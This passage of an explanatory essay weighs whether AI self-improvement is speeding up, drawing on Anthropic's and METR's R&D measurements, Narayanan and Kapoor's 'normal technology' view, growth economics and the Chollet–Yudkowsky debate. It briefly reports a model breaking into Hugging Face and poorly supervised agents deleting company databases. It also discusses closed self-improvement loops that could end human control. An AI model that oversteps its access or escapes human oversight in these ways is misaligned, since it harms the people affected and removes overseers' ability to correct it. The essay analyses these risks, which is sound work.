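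Bauschard also uses the loose criterion, arguing that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of it to build better AI. One of his examples is an October proof that lowered the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, which takes up most of AI models' computing time. Earlier records of this kind sped up multiplication only for matrices too large for any real computer, so the proof may not reduce the computing that AI needs. The code that AI writes for AI companies is more direct evidence that AI's output is used to build better AI.

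The "point of no return" is the hardest criterion to apply. The feedback loops Altman describes are reasons to expect faster progress, but they do not show that nobody could stop it. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks that winter, which shows that one company can still slow down, but not that every company and country could do so together.

Altman's gentle version is also hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that each new ability can count as a sign of it, because it begins while people are in control and daily life seems normal. An uneventful day fits the theory too, so it becomes testable only when someone says how fast AI research should be speeding up if it is true.

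### Whether the speakers' interests matter

Altman, Musk, Clark and Amodei all gain if investors believe them. Musk's January podcast came out as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) notes that he had predicted human-level AI for 2025, then moved the date to 2026. *Forbes* put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September, according to 凤凰网. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

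People at AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to give their word little weight, especially on figures that only their companies can see, such as the tenfold increase in code that Clark reported. That motive is irrelevant to a proof that anyone can check. People outside the companies have also made related claims. Johnson reports that four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. Their claim was about AI's ability and doesn't imply that AI is improving itself.

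The speakers' defenders can also point out that several of them want AI development to slow down. Amodei wants companies to hold back so that safety work can catch up, and Altman wants limits on self-improvement. At the IMF meeting, Clark compared AI development to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and complained that his children's toys were more heavily regulated than his work (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). A company that only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to call for laws that delay its products.

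But a warning can also be good advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced his speed limit, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though share prices move for many reasons. Under the limit, Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, while Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days.

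Häggström's complaint weakens Amodei's claim to be acting with restraint, but not the claim that self-improvement is near. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also thinks the companies are moving too fast, and wants them to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Neither critic sells an AI model, and both take the danger more seriously than Amodei does.

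### Whether people are still in charge of the loop

*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) argues that a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that current systems do neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Making a better model takes another training run, which people start. Axios also notes that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing.

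The fixed settings matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's explosion needs machines that design better machines, and a model could write the whole training program for its successor without changing itself. The human part in each cycle is a better objection, because it sets the kind of minimum cycle time that Ord describes. But if people need, say, a month to choose the goals and check the results, AI progress could still speed up a great deal before it reached that limit, because a new model has usually taken much longer.

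Riemer and Peter also deny that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could overtake people. The psychologist Gary Marcus avoids this problem by using a list of ten tasks, which he drew up with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. An AI would have to equal the best human experts on all of them. The tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting legal briefs without invented cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus called it "laughable" to say that AI had passed this point. He wrote that before Anthropic released the Riemann proof, which may well meet the Nobel test, but that is only one of the ten.

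### Whether anyone can recognise a beginning

Seth also argues that people can identify the singularity only in hindsight. Whether something was a beginning depends on what followed. If AI progress levels off in 2028, historians will see 2025 as the middle of a logistic curve, and Altman's event horizon will look as mistaken as von Foerster's 2026 date. If progress keeps speeding up, they may say that Altman was right, or even that he put the start too late.

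That rules out certainty, but people can sometimes recognise a process by its mechanism before they know how it ends. In 1942, physicists could tell from their instruments that each generation of neutrons in the first nuclear reactor was slightly larger than the last, which meant the chain reaction had become self-sustaining. The comparable test for AI is whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down.

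## The view that organisations set the pace

Even if each generation of AI models speeds up work on the next, the world outside the laboratories could change slowly, because hospitals, courts and firms would have to find uses for the new models and then rearrange their work around them. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject forecasts of a fast takeoff.

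### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that forecasts about AI often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt. Better models affect the economy only after passing through all of these steps.

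In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each step. He divides diffusion into early adoption and later, deeper adaptation.

| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Standard tests of AI ability | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
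| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

People can easily underestimate the gap between a model and a product. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. A model that is right nine times out of ten may score very well and still be useless for work in which one error in ten would ruin the firm.

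Adoption also limits innovation. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Developers learn how a system fails when people use it, but people don't use it widely until it rarely fails. Self-driving cars took decades to get through this loop.

Narayanan's favourite cautionary example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be explained by any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

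### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool people can and should keep under control, not something like a separate species with plans of its own. They offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean "minor". In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared the scale of AI's effects to that of the Industrial Revolution.

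"Normal" also does not mean "predictable". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that chatbots had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and by feeding some users' delusions, while the widely expected wave of AI election manipulation had not come. They think technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI with what they call eerie accuracy, but his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong.

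They say that nobody can foresee the social effects of AI even three to five years ahead, which is closer to Vinge's idea of a failure of prediction than their title suggests. But they think the same was true of cars and social media, which involved no superhuman minds. If unpredictable social change were enough for a singularity, there would already have been many.

### The electrification of factories

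Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as his model for slow adaptation. The economic historian Paul David used the same example in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. As HNN, a history news site, retells David's account, electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

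The reason was the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep every machine near the engine. All the belts ran at the same speed, and owners placed each machine to suit the shafts more than the order of the work.

At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work as it was. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order they were used, and a worker could stop one machine while the others kept running.

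By David's figures, the large productivity gains came about forty years after the first generating stations. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points a year in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that rise to the spread of the small motors.

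Much of the delay was rational. Steam-powered factories that still worked were too valuable to knock down, and electricity was expensive at first. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of plant. AI needs fewer new buildings because it reaches offices through computers they already own. The part of the forty years that owners spent waiting for old factories to wear out may therefore not recur. The time spent learning might recur, but David's figures do not separate these two causes of delay. He later gathered more evidence against sceptics who thought the spread of electricity had little in common with that of computers.

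### The weakest link

Economists make this argument more generally, saying that output depends on whatever improves least. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours of that work instantly. The job now takes 10 hours, and no further improvement in AI's part can make it faster. Clark's AI scientists would face the same limit while they waited for drug trials.

| Share of the job that AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as a person | Speed-up if AI is instant |
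|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

The right-hand column supports both sides of the dispute. Automating the first 90% of a job yields at most a tenfold gain, however good the AI is. But automating the next nine percentage points raises that limit another tenfold, and automating the last point removes it. Slow gains so far are therefore poor evidence about what will happen as automation nears 100%.

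Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. If production needs two tasks, done in amounts Y₁ and Y₂, output in their model has the form

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The two economists assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. With σ = ½ the formula becomes

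Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If both tasks are at 2, output is 1. If a machine raises Y₁ to infinity, output only doubles to 2, the level of the task that did not improve. This is the same arithmetic as in the 100-hour job. It also implies that infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of US output.

Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the people using them are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

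Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. The gain comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. The estimate is fragile because the economists identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

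In their model of the future, automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Weak links therefore delay an explosion in this model but don't prevent one. Jones writes that growth can't speed up much until the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

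Economists and AI optimists disagree about when the bottlenecks will be gone. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a commentary on the paper, says the two camps differ largely in how seriously they take bottlenecks. The equation can't settle the disagreement, because it only gives the consequences of automating a certain share of tasks by a certain date, and the date has to come from somewhere else. Jones and Tonetti base their date on the past speed of automation, so their slower forecast holds only if AI automates new tasks at about the speed that earlier machines did.

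### Anthropic's chart and Narayanan's reply

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI had taken over. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to see how much of the next AI system is built by AI. The company rates tasks on a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works alone. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a broad instruction and a person only supervises.

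Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none had reached level 5, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude study and grade the work. If Claude overrates its own contribution, these figures are too high, but that bias wouldn't easily explain such a steep rise unless it had grown too.

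Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching explosion. Narayanan replied on Substack that the inference skips several steps, each of which can fail:

1. Delegating a task is not the same as automating it, because a person may still need to explain it and check the result.
2. A process can stay partly manual after every task in it is automatic, because someone has to choose the tasks and fit the results together.
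3. Even a fully automatic process may not bring faster progress. Researchers can produce more without learning more, a problem that Narayanan thinks already affects science.
4. Faster progress may come from people with better tools, without any AI that builds its own successor.
5. AI that does build its successor may still run into limits outside itself, so an intelligence explosion need not follow.

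He also predicts that as the chart fills up, people will be able to give AI any work they understand well enough to describe as a task. They will be left with the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential. He therefore expects that automating every defined task in most office jobs would cause no sudden jump.

The first four steps are a fair correction to anyone who reads 26% as a quarter of the way to an explosion. The prediction is less secure, because nothing in the argument shows that choosing what to do next will always need a person. That work is hard to specify now, but so was much of programming until recently.

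### Software engineering as the precedent

Narayanan bases his expectation on what happened to programmers. In 2025 many people hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would lose their jobs. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Narayanan says these companies release software somewhat faster, with unclear benefit to users, and still employ engineers.

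Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has eliminated almost all the work of writing code, but that was never most of the job. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding.

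Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, where AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The 100-hour job would show the same gain if writing code used to take about 26% of the work and AI made it eight times as fast. That share is well inside the range from the earlier studies. Counting releases may understate the benefit, though, because developers wrote about six times as much code for each release as before, and some of the extra code probably did something useful.

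Employment has changed less than headlines suggest. When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In 2025, New York began asking companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year said yes. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, however, and economists at the Federal Reserve do find an effect on hiring. They estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

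Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better AI to remove the outer layers. Once AI can make a particular product decision, every competitor can make it equally well, so the decisions that matter move to a higher level. Customers and courts also want a person to be accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who doesn't lift the load but is responsible for it.

People may well insist on human accountability, whatever AI can do. The argument's other claim, that decisions keep moving upwards, is weaker because it assumes that people will stay better than AI at the highest-level ones, which believers in a takeoff deny.

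### Whether an AI laboratory has to wait

Most of the speed limits in Narayanan's table lie outside the company that builds the model. An AI laboratory can use a new model on its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals to retrain their staff or parliaments to change the law. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds that serious AI companies have little reason to automate any other job first, except to raise money. If that is right, slow diffusion elsewhere is weak evidence about the speed of the research loop.

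METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gathered some evidence on this during an 11-week study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up within a year. Its estimate of the current speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

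A doubling would be a large change for the company, but it is well within the tenfold ceiling for a job that is 90% automated. Anthropic's staff still seem to impose such a ceiling. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read what their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. If people could answer at once, the same agents could do more than twice as much, though Hochstein notes that it isn't clear from the study whether the idle time matters to the business.

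How much people limit the pace of such a laboratory depends on how much of its progress comes from their work rather than from other things, such as computing power. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would require gains about ten times as large as it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research took this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and guessed that about 5 times as fast would be enough to double progress.

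For the 100-hour job, similar assumptions can produce these two very different figures. The gain needed is 40-fold if staff work makes up 51% of the job, and 5-fold if it makes up 62.5%. Real research is more complicated, but the example shows why informed people can disagree so widely about how close a laboratory is to much faster progress. METR's later finding favours Redwood's guess, unless Anthropic's staff had become 40 times as fast by October.

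### New firms and AI-assisted reorganisation

Old firms may be slow to change, but new ones can use AI from the start and never acquire the old habits. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly describes such a firm. Winsome Marketing, a marketing company's blog, reports Anthropic's claim that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If firms like that undersell their older rivals, the economy can change even if the rivals don't adapt.

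Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to judge "AI-native" businesses. During electrification, new and fast-growing industries were among the first to give each machine its own motor, because they were building factories anyway. They helped bring about the change, but it still took decades. A software firm can grow much faster than a factory because it has little to build, but a new hospital or bank needs licences and the public's trust before it can replace an old one.

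AI, unlike the electric motor, might also help with the reorganisation itself. It can rewrite old software, draft new procedures and teach people to use them. Anthropic's employees already spend part of their time building tools to keep track of their agents. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the last 5% of a process, such as taste or bureaucracy, can limit the overall gain to 20 times. But it adds that newcomers sometimes go around a bottleneck instead of removing it, as Indian drug makers did in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines.

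This reply works best where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or time. Reorganisation also changes who has authority, who keeps a job and who is held responsible for mistakes, and people who lose out won't necessarily agree to a better plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would deliberately keep some of these obstacles, through liability law, regulation and professional norms. To that extent they recommend a slow future as well as predict one, and a country that wanted to move faster could choose differently.

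### What would count against the view

The 2025 essay makes predictions to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The clearest is that large economic effects will take decades, which would be wrong if AI transformed most industries within a few years. Mass layoffs of software engineers would also be strong evidence against the essay's view, because it identifies software engineering as the profession where AI is furthest along and regulation protects workers least.

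Their deeper claim is much harder to refute. In the 2025 guide, they reduce their thesis to this claim, that a long chain of causes connects AI's abilities to its effects on society and that people can act at many points along it. They call the claim very weak and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. It would hold under a wide range of outcomes, including some that Altman would call a singularity. The dispute over gradual change is therefore about the speed limits, since both sides can accept that the chain exists.

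Their position on self-improvement has become more open. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside AI. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his September note he accepted that "full" self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, could end human control, and argued that governments should regulate it directly. OpenAI said the same month that no such loop existed yet.

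Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with commentators who think people are unlikely to stay in control of AI because paying them to supervise it costs too much. They think the few stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases spread widely because such carelessness is unusual. But they also say figures are lacking on whether poorly supervised AI is becoming more common in high-stakes work, and they call this one of the most critical gaps in the data.

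## The view that knowledge is collective and gets harder to extend

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply mostly outside the AI laboratory. Two other arguments for gradual change are about research itself, so they apply inside the laboratory too. The first is that intelligence belongs to whole societies, with their tools and institutions, and that a machine cleverer than any person would add only a little to it. The second is that every discovery makes the next one harder, whoever is looking for it. People often combine these arguments, but either could be true without the other.

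### Vinding's two models

The philosopher Magnus Vinding traces much of the dispute about AI takeoff to two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean one mind's cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The second requires much more than the first. Reaching the Moon, for example, takes mines, machine tools, fuel plants and thousands of trained people, as well as thinking.

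Vinding then describes two models of progress. In one, individual thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so growth explodes once machines think better than people in enough areas. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky come close to this view. In the other, which Vinding favours, thinking is one bottleneck among many. The tools of each period largely determine which new tools people can make, and this set of tools has been improving itself for centuries. If combustion engines had vanished in 1950, technical progress would have reversed, however clever the engineers were. In this model, software that outthinks people would speed up one part of the system, but growth would stay roughly on its old path.

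Vinding's main evidence is that human brains haven't grown in the past 20,000 years. Some groups back then may even have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average. Over the same period, economic growth rose from almost nothing to several per cent a year, so the change must have come from culture and tools. This is a good reason to think tools matter enormously, but we can't use it to estimate how much improving brains would add to growth, because brains didn't improve during that time.

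Vinding also points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. World output has doubled roughly three times since 1960 without growth speeding up. In DeLong's estimates, three doublings had always brought a clear acceleration before, though the ancient part of that series is mostly guesswork. Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence, which seems right because slower population growth explains part of the decline, as a reader noted, and computers that are good at arithmetic don't thereby do a researcher's job.

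Physical limits are another reason for doubt. Electric motors and power lines already work at around 90% efficiency, so their efficiency cannot double, and messages already cross the world at close to the speed of light. The same reader thought Vinding had picked unusually mature technologies. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and actual ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1% of its sunlight into food.

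### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that all intelligence is specialised. A human brain suits a human body and a human upbringing, and might not survive more than a few days in an octopus. Improving a brain without changing its surroundings therefore achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't by itself raise a factory's output. He added that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world, and that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.

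Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole, not any one mind, will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI could then build a better one, any more than a single person could. He accepted that civilisation improves its own tools, but thought it had been doing so for a long time and had made only linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

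Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had supported his claim about specialisation with a theorem known as "no free lunch", which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it is irrelevant, and he uses a coin to explain why. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and have seen M heads and N tails. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

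(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, this rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss is heads. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because tails would follow four heads as often as heads would. But some coins are biased, and the world generally repeats its patterns. A method that learns from patterns will therefore work in far more real situations than one that doesn't, and "general" intelligence can mean this kind of breadth.

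He also gave examples of a single player outdoing a large group. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, surpassed in three days what people had learned over many generations with libraries of recorded games. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, because speech connects them so slowly.

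Both examples are games, in which a computer can try a move and see the result at once, whereas a chemist has to wait for the reaction. That wait affects how fast an AI could learn, even if Yudkowsky is right that there is no sharp line between Go and research.

Chollet's most testable claim was that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast, even if they had to run smaller experiments. Nobody can check that number. But if METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is right that the company's pace on well-defined tasks doubled mostly because of AI assistance, a shortage of intellectual labour had been holding the work back, and Chollet was wrong about the bottleneck.

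### Societies of thought

Someone can agree with Chollet that intelligence is collective and still expect an intelligence explosion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that every earlier explosion was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on knowledge that no individual had to rediscover, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions, an idea close to Shalizi's. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

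The three expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They write that this explosion "is already here". By "explosion" they mean the arrival of a new kind of group. They give no growth rate, so their claim fits either a slow or a fast takeoff.

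Their main evidence is an experiment on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the essay, tested two such models and several ordinary ones on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Another AI model then checked the answers for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by a reply, a change of viewpoint, or a disagreement. After adjusting for the greater length of its answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than an ordinary model built on the same base, and about 21 points more likely to change viewpoint.

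To find out whether conversation helps, the team altered a small model while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine some given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers had found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies words like "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed it, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

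They also trained a still smaller model on such puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It still began to question and contradict itself. In another test, they first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues with the same correct answers. The dialogue group then learned faster. For one type of model, the dialogue group reached 40% accuracy after 150 training steps, against about 18% for the monologue group.

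The result for "Oh!" is less general than it looks because the researchers chose that pattern from thousands. Randomly chosen conversational patterns beat randomly chosen non-conversational ones by only about four percentage points. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, so the gain may come more from checking than from anything social. Results from small models and arithmetic puzzles are limited evidence for Evans and colleagues' claim that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks.

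Even if they are right, the experiment is a problem for Chollet and Vinding, because all the voices in these debates came from one model. If good thinking requires a group, a single machine can apparently supply one. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a simulated group or one mind imagining a group, but the answer hardly matters for the question of takeoff.

### The idea production function

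The argument that ideas get harder to find would hold for one mind or for many. Economists express it with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to research effort and to the stock of ideas that people already have. A common form is

(1/A) dA/dt = αS / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, research never gets harder, and a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. Kremer assumes this and counts the whole population as researchers. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the amount each researcher adds to the growth rate.

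When β is above zero, growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising. The required balance is

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β

If AI restores the feedback loop that Alexander describes, better technology would itself supply the extra effort. Suppose AI does all the research, β is 1, and technology's first doubling takes ten years. The pace of later doublings then depends on how much each one adds to AI's research effort.

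| Each doubling of technology multiplies research effort by | Successive doubling times in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 40, 80 … | Growth fades |
| 1.5 | 10, 13, 18, 24 … | Growth fades more slowly |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | Growth stays steady |
| 3 | 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 … | Technology becomes infinite in year 30 |

In the top row, AI has taken over research but gets no better at it, and growth fades just as it would with a fixed number of people. In the bottom row, research becomes twice as hard with each doubling of technology, but effort triples, so growth explodes. For other values of β, growth explodes if each doubling of technology multiplies effort by more than 2^β, and fades if it multiplies effort by less. Knowing that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't settle the question without a measure of how much harder.

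### How fast research gets harder

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the research effort behind it. It measures effort as the number of highly educated workers that research spending could have hired.

Their most famous case is Moore's law. Chipmakers kept up its pace from 1971 to 2014, but their research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half, which together imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

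The table gives some of their estimates, with the extra effort that each value of β implies.

| What grows | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Effort needed to keep the same growth rate after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Sales of listed US companies | Three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US productivity | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 10.6 times |
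| Wheat yields (lower estimate) | 1969–2009 | 3.3% | 3.7 | 13 times |

Chips have by far the smallest β, although their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. It fell quickly because companies put so much research into chips that they used up the easier ideas sooner. The values of β also depend on what is doubling. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times in the period, whereas American productivity takes over 40 years to double once, so a doubling of one isn't equivalent to a doubling of the other.

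The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) keeps the 18-fold figure for chips. Nintil, a science and technology blog, mentions a follow-up that found the same decline outside the United States.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenged this view more seriously. It tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research had risen. Firms that patented more still grew more, by a fairly steady amount, but firms' average growth after accounting for patents had declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, researchers are finding ideas as easily as ever, and something else is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

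Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company can file three where it once filed one. The new study also doesn't challenge the chip figures, because Bloom and his colleagues counted transistors there, not ideas. But it does weaken the common reading of the 41-fold figure. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains why this matters for AI. If the problem is that each researcher produces less, the solution is more researchers, and AI could supply them. But if the problem arises after the invention, a huge number of AI researchers would mainly produce more inventions that firms do little with.

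### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure against Bostrom, who argued that intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by resistance to improvement. Bostrom assumed that computer capacity had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. A constant percentage gain is a larger absolute gain each time, so constant effort would mean that resistance was falling as machines improved. If AI systems also put in more effort as they became more intelligent, their intelligence would grow along a hyperbola. But the effort was not constant, so on this evidence improvement has been getting harder.

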